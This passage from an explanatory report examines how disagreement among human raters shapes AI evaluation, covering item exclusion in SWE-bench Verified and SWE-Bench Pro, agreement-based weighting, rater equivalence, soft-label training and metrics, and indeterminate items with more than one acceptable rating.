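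In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) tested the idea on real ratings. Twenty students read ten texts and marked the first appearance of each word as "old" if it was related in meaning to an earlier word and "new" if it wasn't. An item counted as easy if at least 17 of the 20 students agreed, hard if roughly 12 to 16 agreed, and very hard if they were almost evenly divided. They then trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of items, repeating the experiment with 25 random divisions into training and test data.

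| Training data | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
| Hard items only | 0.620 | 0.626 |

Adding the hard items lowered scores on easy test items by 1.7 points and raised scores on hard ones by 1.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 25 runs reused the same data, which makes such tests overstate significance. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the average score would fall by 0.3 points. The experiment therefore confirms that hard case bias exists, but it gives developers little reason to discard hard items if users will also ask hard questions.

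The classifier's mistakes suggest that a better model would be another remedy. The classifier had only two features, one based on how newspapers use words and the other on dictionary definitions. One hard item was "deck", which the dictionary feature linked to "buy" through rare senses involving bribes and packets of drugs. After training on items like this, the classifier gave the dictionary feature less weight and missed clear connections, such as the one between "stall" and "market". A model that could tell which sense of "deck" was meant might have learned from the hard items without missing the clear connections. Modern language models can usually tell, so the size of the effect in 2014 is a poor guide to its size today.

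### Higher scores on easier tests

Excluding split items usually raises scores, even though the systems haven't improved. In the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, Gemini 3 matched the majority label for an enlarged heart on about 76% of all X-rays, but on 91% of those where the five radiologists agreed. A hospital that saw only the 91% figure would expect far fewer disputed readings than it would get.

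The filter would also leave very few patients in the test with an enlarged heart, presumably because radiologists find it easier to agree that a heart is normal. A program that always answered "normal" would score about 96% on the filtered set, more than Gemini 3.

Medical researchers call this kind of problem spectrum bias. It arises when a study evaluates a diagnostic test on people who are easier to diagnose than the patients doctors will use it on. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. A study that compares patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers will report that the test detects 95% of cases. In a clinic where half the patients with the disease are at an early stage, it will detect about 78%. Dropping patients whose diagnosis is doubtful has a similar effect, because they tend to have mild or unusual symptoms. The test will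 probably also raise more false alarms in the clinic, since people there often have some other illness that looks similar.

The comparison with medicine holds only for split items that have a correct answer. A patient with doubtful symptoms either has the disease or doesn't, and a biopsy or a few months of waiting may show which. No such test exists for the original ibuprofen question, because the correct answer depends on a patient the question doesn't describe. Marking a plain "yes" right or wrong on that item doesn't measure the system's skill, so removing the item doesn't inflate the score in the same sense.

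Beigman Klebanov and Beigman make the same distinction. They argue for excluding items when the theory behind the labels can't yet determine the answer, and they contrast such items with medical conditions, which presumably have a true label even in the hardest cases. They also recommend studying the hard items and returning them to the test once the theory can handle them. Their argument therefore gives little support for dropping disputed medical answers because the experts were unsure.

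Dropping an item can hide a system's weakness even when the item has no correct rating. People do ask chatbots about ibuprofen without mentioning their kidneys, and a benchmark without such questions can't show whether a chatbot asks about the user's kidneys. Disagreement may also be concentrated on dangerous topics. The three psychiatrists differed more over replies about suicidal thoughts than over replies about ADHD, so a disagreement filter would probably have removed more of the replies about suicidal thoughts.

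### Screening SWE-bench

The best-documented exclusion in AI evaluation concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an AI system a code repository and a bug report, then runs hidden tests on its fix. In one task, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with an exact wording that the report didn't mention. Programmers had agreed on the wording in a discussion that the AI system never sees, so a good fix without that wording would fail.

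In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the report was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one developer who saw a serious problem was enough to remove a task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

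GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. If every removed task had been impossible, the score would have risen to about 50%. The figures imply that GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the removed tasks, so at least some of them were usable. OpenAI acknowledges that its rule was overzealous. When one objection is enough to remove a task, three developers who each independently object to one good task in five will remove almost half of the good tasks.

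The new benchmark also had a smaller share of tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, which could have raised the score by itself. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within each group. This is good evidence that the screening removed unfair tasks, but it isn't conclusive, because the screening may also have removed the harder tasks within each group.

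Many bad tasks still got through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because good models tend to keep failing flawed tasks, but at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had been confident that the benchmark's overall rate was between 5% and 10%, partly because three people had checked every task.

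GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the hidden test required a setting with a particular name, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's published history. An item with an unstated condition can therefore favor a system that has seen the answer over one that reasons well from the question. A larger test would not average out this advantage, so it is a stronger reason to remove such items than the noise described by the coin-flip model.

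In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu looked for the remaining faults in all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They had two AI models read each task's description and tests and decide whether a competent programmer's correct fix could fail. Together, the models flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict, 4% of the tasks known to be fine, and 23% of the full benchmark. The 30 best AI systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

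Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed fixes, and 61% now passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each system's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30 systems. The researchers call these gains an upper bound, since a looser test also lets bad fixes through. When they forced the model to loosen unflagged tests, 29% of the failed fixes passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the fixes they inspected had missed a related case that the original test correctly checked.

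### Questions that strong models fail

Most benchmarks don't have three experts per question, but many have answers from dozens of AI models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses those answers to find bad questions. Benchmarks usually summarise a model by its average score. If that one number captures a model's ability, then better models should do better on every question, and models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right. A question that breaks this pattern, such as one that weak models pass and strong ones fail, is worth checking.

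The researchers applied this test to nine benchmarks and, for most of them, gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions to review. On the benchmark where the test did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. Many of the invalid medical questions depended on information they didn't state. Some left out test results or symptoms needed to choose between two diagnoses, and others asked for the "second most common" cause of something without giving a place or a year. A safety benchmark contained a request, written in slang, for a character who was a scheming South Asian "bird". Models that took "bird" literally wrote harmless stories about birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

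This method can find faults that human agreement would miss, because it doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a problem. But it also flags good questions that measure something unusual. Suppose a benchmark has 95 questions that reward confident answers and 5 that reward asking the user for a missing fact. If the most confident models are the worst at asking, those 5 questions will look faulty. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when a benchmark tests more than one ability. Their experts decided which flagged questions were invalid. A team that removed flagged questions without this review would gradually narrow its benchmark to whatever most of its questions already measure.

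Many invalid questions also don't need removing, because a better grader would fix the problem without any change to their wording. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 93% of those the only fault was in the automatic grading. For one question about the price of ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

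### Dropping disputed training examples

Developers who train models on AI judges' scores have also begun to filter by disagreement. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* on a small language model being trained to answer medical questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and two AI judges scored each answer against a list of criteria. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. When the judges' scores for an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers gave it the average score of the other answers, so it had no influence on the training.

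Averaging the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised this to 0.347. Using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge gave 0.338, so most of the gain from dropping answers came from undoing the harm of averaging in a weaker judge.

The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the scores were as follows, compared with 0.266 for the untrained model.

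| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

The differences in score more likely come from variation between training runs, since it is hard to see why dropping 2% of answers would hurt, dropping 5% would help and dropping 9% would hurt again. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for this variation. The researchers also chose the 5% setting because it did best on HealthBench questions, and then reported the gain on the same benchmark.

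The same cutoff also raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364 with another pair of judges. But for science questions, the researchers chose the cutoff on one half of the test and measured the gain on the other, and the improvement over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant. Dropping disputed answers may well help, though probably by less than the gains measured on HealthBench.

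Liu and colleagues themselves warn that this filtering can harm safety. If one judge notices a dangerous dose and the other misses it, their scores will be far apart. The filter will then discard the answer, and the model won't learn from the danger that one judge caught.

### Repairing items and reporting them separately

A maintainer who finds a bad item can often fix it instead of removing it. Bad items can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after an audit of these tasks.

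The benchmark's makers responded in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. If a task's hidden tests checked something that the instructions didn't mention, engineers added the requirement to the instructions, or discarded the task if stating the requirement would have given away the solution. They almost never changed the tests, because loosening a test to fit a vague instruction changes what the benchmark measures. A repair counted only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a solution from the new instructions that passed the tests.

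One task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test expected "Sample", but the instructions led systems to answer "Sample.app". No system had solved the task, but after the engineers added an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems they tested solved it. A filter would have thrown away a task that needed only a few more words. The ibuprofen question can also be repaired by adding "The user is a healthy adult", but it would then no longer test how a system handles the missing fact.

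Another alternative to exclusion is to keep difficult items and report their results separately. Dan and colleagues did this with 51 difficult tasks that experts had checked for faults. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, while the two were practically tied on the other 591 tasks. Without the difficult tasks, the systems would have looked equally good. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the benchmark's makers selected tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, which puts a model at a disadvantage if its own failures helped select the tasks.

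### Excluding items after seeing the scores

Excluding items is most misleading when the people choosing them know which system will benefit. Suppose systems A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right, including 30 split items that only A got right and 30 that only B got right. A's developer reviews A's mistakes and finds that 15 of the split items that only B got right are ambiguous. Dropping them leaves A with 800 of 985 and B with 785, a lead of 1.5 points. Even if all 15 objections are correct, A leads because nobody looked for ambiguity among the items that A got right.

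The 138-task audit of SWE-bench Verified could have had this effect, because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Removing the flawed ones would have raised o3's score more than the score of a model that had failed on other flawed tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of publishing a trimmed version.

A team can reduce the risk by relying on evidence that it didn't produce and publishing what it removed. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training AI programmers, excluded 113 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and gave a reason for each. Nearly all the exclusions came from a published audit. Of these, 83 tasks had a documented fault in the specification, 26 others had been found underspecified by AI models from two different families, and 3 had an official solution that failed the task's tests. The remaining exclusion came from OpenAI's audit. Anyone who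 suspects that the exclusions favoured the paper's model can put the 113 tasks back and score the model again.

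## Reweighting items and scoring against each rater

Excluding a split item gives it no weight in the final score, while using the majority label gives it as much weight as a unanimous item. As a middle option, a team can compare the system with each rater separately and average the results. If raters split 6 to 4 on a yes/no item, the system earns 0.6 of a point for the majority's answer and 0.4 for the minority's.

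Scoring against each rater works for systems that answer the same question as the raters, such as an AI judge that marks replies as safe or unsafe. Resnick and colleagues recommend averaging these scores, rather than scoring against the average label, for most tasks that have no answer key.

### Objectivity and equanimity

The recommendation depends on two properties of the task. A task has objectivity if each item has a correct answer whatever the raters think. A scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, but whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it. A task has equanimity if a wrong answer does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. A missed tumour is equally bad for the patient either way, but a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have.

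| Does each item have a correct answer? | Are all errors equally harmful? | Can the team get the correct answers? | How to score the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | There are none | Against each rater, then average |
| Yes | No | Either | Against each rater, then average |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Against the correct answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No method is justified |

For items with no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues define a system's value as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater. Scoring the system against one random rater per item is therefore unbiased (right on average), and using more raters makes the result less dependent on chance. Scoring it against the majority vote is biased. Suppose that for each item in a test, 60% of people would say yes, and a system always says yes. It would agree with a random rater 60% of the time, but with the majority of 101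 raters 98% of the time.

If items have correct answers but obvious errors are worse, averaging over raters is only a practical choice. It penalises obvious errors more, though not necessarily by the right amount. It also penalises subtle errors less, even when they are worse. A user may notice that a recommended dose is absurd, but is unlikely to notice a dangerous dose that most raters missed.

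When all errors are equally harmful and the correct answers are unavailable, a team can't determine a system's accuracy from human labels, even if it knows how accurate the labels are. Suppose 90% of the labels are right. A perfect system will score 90% against them. A system that is right on only 80% of the items will also score 90% if it repeats every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the items.

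A larger panel may even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A answers all 128 yes/no items correctly and system B answers them all incorrectly. Each rater is right 90% of the time on 28 of the items but only 40% of the time on the other 100, perhaps because of a common misconception. On average, A agrees with a single rater on 65.2 items and B on 62.8. But A agrees with the majority of three raters on only 62.4 items and B on 65.6, so the panel ranks B higher.

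Resnick and colleagues think this situation is uncommon because three conditions have to hold at once, but all three can hold for medical advice. Whether a dose is dangerous has a correct answer, the harm to the patient doesn't depend on how many raters noticed the danger, and benchmark builders rarely learn what happened to the patient. The researchers propose obtaining the correct answers for at least a sample of the items.

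### How much a split item counts

For yes/no items, averaging a system's score over raters amounts to weighting each item by how much the raters agreed. A system that matches the majority scores p, the majority's share of the ratings, and a system that doesn't scores 1 − p. Every system therefore gets at least 1 − p on the item, and matching the majority adds 2p − 1. This ranks systems exactly as majority labels would if each item had a weight of 2p − 1.

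Other agreement weights discount split items much less. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), describes a version of the F1 score from CrowdTruth, a project that studied disagreement among crowd workers. When calculating recall, the share of positive items that a system finds, this version weights each item by how closely its votes resemble a unanimous "yes". For two possible answers, the weight is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the share of raters who said yes.

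| Raters' votes | Weight with majority labels | Weight when averaging over raters | Weight in CrowdTruth recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9–1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 8–2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 6–4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 5–5 | 1, after a coin toss | 0 | 0.71 |

Even mild weighting can change results. In one of the survey's tasks, labelling words by part of speech, a model trained on experts' labels beat one trained on crowd votes by 11.1 points on ordinary F1 but by only 5.8 points on CrowdTruth's version.

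The choice can also determine which system scores higher. Suppose ten raters all agree on eight items and split 6 to 4 on two others. System A matches the raters on seven of the unanimous items and the majority on both split items. System B matches them on all eight unanimous items but gives the minority's answer on both split items.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.90 | 0.80 |
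| Average over raters | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Split items excluded | 0.875 | 1.00 |

By majority label, A gains two points over B on the split items and loses one on a clear item. Averaged over raters, A's advantage on the two split items is only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points, which is less than the point it loses on the clear item. It would need the same advantage on five split items to make up for that point. A's total is 7 + 2 × 0.6 = 8.2 points out of 10, and B's is 8 + 2 × 0.4 = 8.8. If raters had split 8 to 2 on both items instead, A would have scored 8.6 and B 8.4.

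When an item has more than two possible answers, a system's score is the share of raters who gave the same answer. On the sentence pair about boats and their pilots, a system that answers "neutral" scores 0.45 and one that answers "contradiction" scores 0.48, whereas the first system would score 0 against the majority label.

Small panels exaggerate the weights, but this doesn't bias the scores. An evenly divided item should have a weight of 0. With three raters, its weight is 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they don't, for an average weight of 0.5. But the panel's majority falls on each side equally often, so the extra weight is as likely to raise a system's score as to lower it.

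Averaging over raters does much less for ratings on a scale if the team measures squared error. A system's average squared distance from the raters equals its squared distance from their mean plus the variance of their ratings. The variance is the same for every system, so scoring against each rater separately still favors the system closest to their mean. On the ibuprofen answer, a system that predicts a 3, which no rater gave, has an average squared error of 3.4, compared with 7.4 for a system that predicts a 5.

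### Rater equivalence

In the two-system example, B's score of 0.88 needs a human score for comparison. If 60% of all raters side with the majority on the split items, two random raters agree on such an item 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). One rater therefore scores about 0.90 against another, so both systems score lower than a single rater, even though B got every clear item right.

Resnick and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of raters whose combined judgment scores as well as the system. The calculation goes as follows:

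1. Set one rater's labels aside to serve as the answers.
2. Combine the labels of k other raters and score the result against those answers. Score the system against the same answers.
3. Repeat with other choices of raters and average the scores, then do the same for other values of k.
4. Find the panel size at which the human score reaches the system's score.

The result can be a fraction. A rater equivalence of 2.4 means the system does as well as asking three people about 40% of the items and two people about the rest.

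A poor method for combining the raters' labels makes the panel look weak and the system look strong. The researchers prefer a method that learns from the other items in the dataset. If 90% of the other items with two yeses and a no then received another yes, the method predicts a 90% chance of yes for an item with the same labels. Raw vote shares would give a prediction of 100% after a single yes.

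Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images people prefer, had a rater equivalence of 2.39 with the better method and 11.41 with raw shares. By the better estimate, votes that often numbered in the hundreds or thousands were less informative than a poll of three people. A classifier that predicted how credible people would find news events had a rater equivalence of only 0.48, so asking one person about just under half the events and guessing the average for the rest would have worked as well.

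A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments had a rater equivalence of 4.24, which rose to 7.63 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Its makers had estimated that its performance fell between that of three and five raters, but they used a different sample of comments and treated the majority of ten raters as the correct answer. The 7.63 figure has a wide margin of error because an eighth or ninth rater barely improves the human score.

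A high rater equivalence means a system matches a panel of that size at predicting what another rater from the same group would say, not that it is as accurate as the panel.

### Comparing whole distributions

Many systems can give probabilities instead of a single answer, and a team can compare these with the shares in an item's soft label. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

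Here pₖ is the share of raters who gave rating k, and qₖ is the probability the system assigned to that rating. Lower scores are better. On an item that split 60–40, predicting 60–40 scores 0.673 (with natural logarithms), predicting 50–50 scores 0.693, and predicting 90–10 scores 0.984.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) point out in *Same Target, Different Basins* that cross-entropy against a soft label equals the expected penalty against one randomly chosen rater. Scoring against soft labels is therefore another way of scoring against each rater, and it rewards honest probabilities. Percent agreement doesn't, because on a 60–40 item a model always scores best by putting all its probability on the majority's answer.

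Cross-entropy is hard to compare across items. A perfect prediction on a 60–40 item scores 0.673, which is worse than the 0.511 a system gets for giving the right answer only a 60% chance on a unanimous item. Subtracting the raters' entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, fixes this and leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match on any item. But both measures become infinite if one rater in 100 picks an answer to which the system gave zero probability.

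Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy sometimes gives "fairly paradoxical results" and that Manhattan distance behaves more intuitively for yes/no labels. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the share of raters who chose each label and the probability the system gave it. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, adopted it for a public contest in predicting disagreement. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale probability would have to move to match the raters' distribution.

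These distances can rank predictions differently. On the ibuprofen answer, 40% of raters gave a 1, 10% a 2, 10% a 4 and 40% a 5. A prediction that puts 100% on 3 has the largest possible Manhattan distance, 2.0, while one that puts 100% on 5 has a distance of 1.2. Wasserstein distance reverses the order, with 1.8 for the 3 and 2.0 for the 5, because a 3 is never more than two points from any rating. A team that regards the two groups of raters as separate has reason to be wary of Wasserstein distance here, since it favours a rating that no one gave.

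A system can also get good distance scores on split items by predicting close to 50–50 for every item, as *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes. On a 60–40 item, a 50–50 prediction has a Manhattan distance of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for a 90–10 prediction. The paper therefore also checks whether a model is most uncertain about the items that divided people, which can't be true of a model that makes the same prediction for every item.

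### Training on soft labels

Early tests gave little reason to train on soft labels. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, compared them with combined labels on five language tasks. They copied each training example once for every label it received and weighted the copies by the number of votes. This did no better than combined labels on four tasks. On the fifth, rating the sadness of headlines, it raised the correlation with people's ratings only from 0.446 to 0.450. Removing the training items that raters agreed on least helped on four tasks, at least on the harder test items.

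Uma and colleagues tested more methods on six datasets and found that the best method depended on the scoring. Training on soft labels scored best against the raters' distributions on almost every dataset, but training on experts' labels usually scored best against experts' labels. The main exception was CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that each have about 50 labels from accurate raters. Soft labels scored best there on both measures.

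The two papers used the same collection of tweets but reached opposite conclusions about filtering. Jamison and Gurevych raised F1 from 0.790 to 0.810 by removing low-agreement words from the training data, while Uma and colleagues lost 8 to 12 points. The papers used different models and cutoffs, but the test labels may also have mattered. Jamison and Gurevych scored their models against the crowd's majority label, and Uma and colleagues scored theirs against expert labels. A word that the crowd and the experts label differently is a bad training example when the test uses the crowd's labels, but may be a useful one when it uses the experts'.

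Newer tests favour soft labels more clearly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
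| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The paper reports an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but the figures in its table work out to falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Some fall was to be expected, since the models trained on soft labels were trained to match the distribution of raters' answers, and KL divergence measures how closely they match it. The rise in accuracy on sentence pairs is more impressive, because accuracy counts only the majority's answer as correct. The other two datasets showed no significant change in accuracy.

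Part of the gain comes from making models less confident. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also trained models with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over the other answers. On CIFAR-10H, the cross-entropy was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.626 with smoothing and 0.510 with soft labels. Smoothing achieved nearly half the improvement, even though it uses no information about which photographs divide people. The rest probably came from the votes themselves. When the researchers trained a model on individual votes but gave each photograph the votes for another one, the model's accuracy fell to 12%.

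Soft labels seem to help even with few raters. With five votes per photograph, the cross-entropy was 0.586, well below the 0.728 for majority labels based on all the votes. Showing the model one vote at a time lowered it further, to about 0.56, perhaps because the model is then not trained to match a rough estimate from five people as if it were the exact distribution. That gain is uncertain, since the researchers ran each setting only five times.

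Two other recent papers report similar results. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compares 14 training methods on six datasets and finds that soft labels and separate ratings do best overall. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) finds that soft labels improve accuracy more on ambiguous images than on clear ones.

AI judges can produce soft labels too. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each possible label for a text. In all six comparisons, these probabilities were closer to the distribution of human votes than the models' single most likely labels were. Wang and Li then used both kinds of label to estimate differences between groups of texts, such as how much more hate speech one website has than another. On their own, the probabilities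 gave better estimates than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. After both were corrected with a few hundred human labels, the probabilities gave better estimates in all nine, with 0.6% to 21% less error. An AI judge's probabilities seem worth keeping, but they don't replace human ratings.

### The same weight for different problems

A weight based on disagreement doesn't depend on why the raters disagreed. Suppose three replies each get six votes for "safe" and four for "unsafe", so each gets a weight of 0.2. One contains a dangerous dose that six raters missed because they were skimming. Another is the plain "yes" about ibuprofen, which six raters judged as advice for a healthy adult and four as advice for someone with kidney disease. The third never mentions that it comes from an AI, and four raters believe that every safe reply must.

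That weight is clearly wrong for the dangerous dose, because a system that spots it earns 0.4, less than the 0.6 earned by a system that makes the same mistake as the six raters. For the ibuprofen answer, the votes measure how often raters imagine a kidney patient. If 95% of users are healthy, the proportions should be 95–5 and the weight 0.9. A weight of 0.2 is sensible only for the missing reminder, and only if the raters' values are typical of the people the team wants to serve.

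Carelessness does less damage when it affects every item equally. If each rater clicks the wrong answer with probability e, a majority share of p becomes p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the weight becomes (1 − 2e)(2p − 1). With e at 10%, every weight shrinks by a fifth, which changes the scores without changing the rankings.

Raters are more likely to skim long replies than short ones. In the two-system example, suppose the clear item that A missed was long, and careless mistakes turned its unanimous vote into a 6–4 split. A would then earn 8.6 points and B 8.4. Those few mistakes would reverse the result, and you couldn't tell from the votes whether the raters had been careless or had read carefully and disagreed.

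Removing careless raters first is difficult. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. DICES, the set of chatbot conversations, had 19 spammers among its 123 raters, and a survey of crowd workers had 40 among its 207 respondents. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the rest. On the survey, none of them classified people more accurately than a rule that kept everyone.

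Most of the spammers' answers looked like those of honest raters, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A filter based on agreement may keep someone who always chooses the most common answer and drop a thoughtful dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues found that such filters did best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest raters. A soft label built after heavy filtering may therefore overstate how much raters agree.

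Even when raters are careful, a soft label describes only the people a team happened to ask. Suppose 80% of the raters come from a group that approves of a reply and 20% from a group that doesn't, while users are evenly split between the two. The soft label is then 80–20 and the item's weight is 0.6, but for users they would be 50–50 and 0. Resnick and colleagues accept that their method is biased if the raters differ from the population, and recommend calculating results separately for groups that may judge differently.

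A soft label alone doesn't allow this, because it doesn't show who gave which rating. For one item in the contest run by Leonardelli and colleagues, four raters judged how similar two questions are on a scale from −5 to 5. One question is whether you have seen an alien craft, and the other is whether you have ever seen an alien. The raters gave −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the soft label gives each of those ratings 25%. In the contest's second task, a system must predict each rater's own answer. The datasets identify each rater by a code and record their age and gender, so a researcher can check whether the people who gave high ratings here also do so elsewhere.

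With that information, a team can reweight the raters to match its users, but only on characteristics that it has recorded.

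## Items with more than one correct answer

Knowing who gave each rating doesn't help much if some raters thought two ratings were correct but could record only one. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describe one such item, in which raters decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know it as an insult from the Second World War and answer yes.

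An item is indeterminate if more than one rating is correct for it as written. This can happen because the item leaves out a condition, such as who is talking about William, or because the criterion is vague. A split between raters doesn't by itself make an item indeterminate, because some raters may be wrong, as some must be when radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour.

### What a forced choice hides

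Suppose raters must rate the ibuprofen answer "safe" or "unsafe". A rater's response set is every rating the rater considers reasonable, so here it can be "safe", "unsafe" or both. The table shows four invented panels.

| Accept only "safe" | Accept only "unsafe" | Accept both | Forced choices, safe–unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50–50 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50–50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 20–80 |
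| 0% | 0% | 100% | 20–80 |

The two panels produce the same forced choices for different reasons. The first is split into two camps, each certain that the other is wrong. Everyone in the second finds both ratings reasonable and picks one at random.

The last panel is more misleading. All the raters find both ratings reasonable, but 80% choose "unsafe" to be cautious. The item looks close to consensus, and a benchmark that uses the majority label will mark "safe" as an error, even though every rater would have accepted it. A soft label of 20–80 doesn't help, because it is based on the same forced choices.

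Response sets can miss indeterminacy too. A rater who thinks only of a healthy adult will tick "safe" and nothing else. Raters should therefore be instructed to consider other plausible readings of the item before they answer.

### From response sets to forced choices

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what forced choices do to the checking of AI judges. They set out the mathematics most fully in a preprint, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). For each item, the model is

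O = F(Eθ*)

θ* (theta star) is the share of raters who would hold each response set if they rated carefully. E is the error matrix, which gives the probability that a rater who would carefully tick one set actually ticks another. F is the forced-choice matrix, which gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each rating when only one is allowed. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices, the only part that most datasets contain.

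Suppose that on careful reflection 30% of raters would accept only "safe", 20% only "unsafe" and 50% both. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Apply E. A fifth of the raters who would accept both overlook one of the readings, and they are as likely to miss either. That moves 5% of all raters to "safe" only and 5% to "unsafe" only, leaving 35%, 25% and 40%.
2. Apply F. Of the 40% who still accept both, a quarter choose "safe" and three quarters choose "unsafe". "Safe" gets 35% + 10% = 45% of the forced choices, and "unsafe" gets 25% + 30% = 55%.

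The majority label is "unsafe". Yet on reflection 80% of the raters would accept "safe" and only 70% would accept "unsafe".

A team can't recover θ* from the 45–55 split alone, even if nobody makes mistakes and the team knows that a quarter of the undecided raters choose "safe". Each row of the next table would produce the same forced choices.

| Accept only "safe" | Accept only "unsafe" | Accept both | Total who accept "safe" | Total who accept "unsafe" |
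|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 35% | 25% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

Two observed shares aren't enough to determine three unknown ones. F has two rows and three columns, so its columns can't all be independent, and many values of θ* lead to the same O. Collecting more forced choices would give a more precise estimate of the 45–55 split but wouldn't rule out any of those values.

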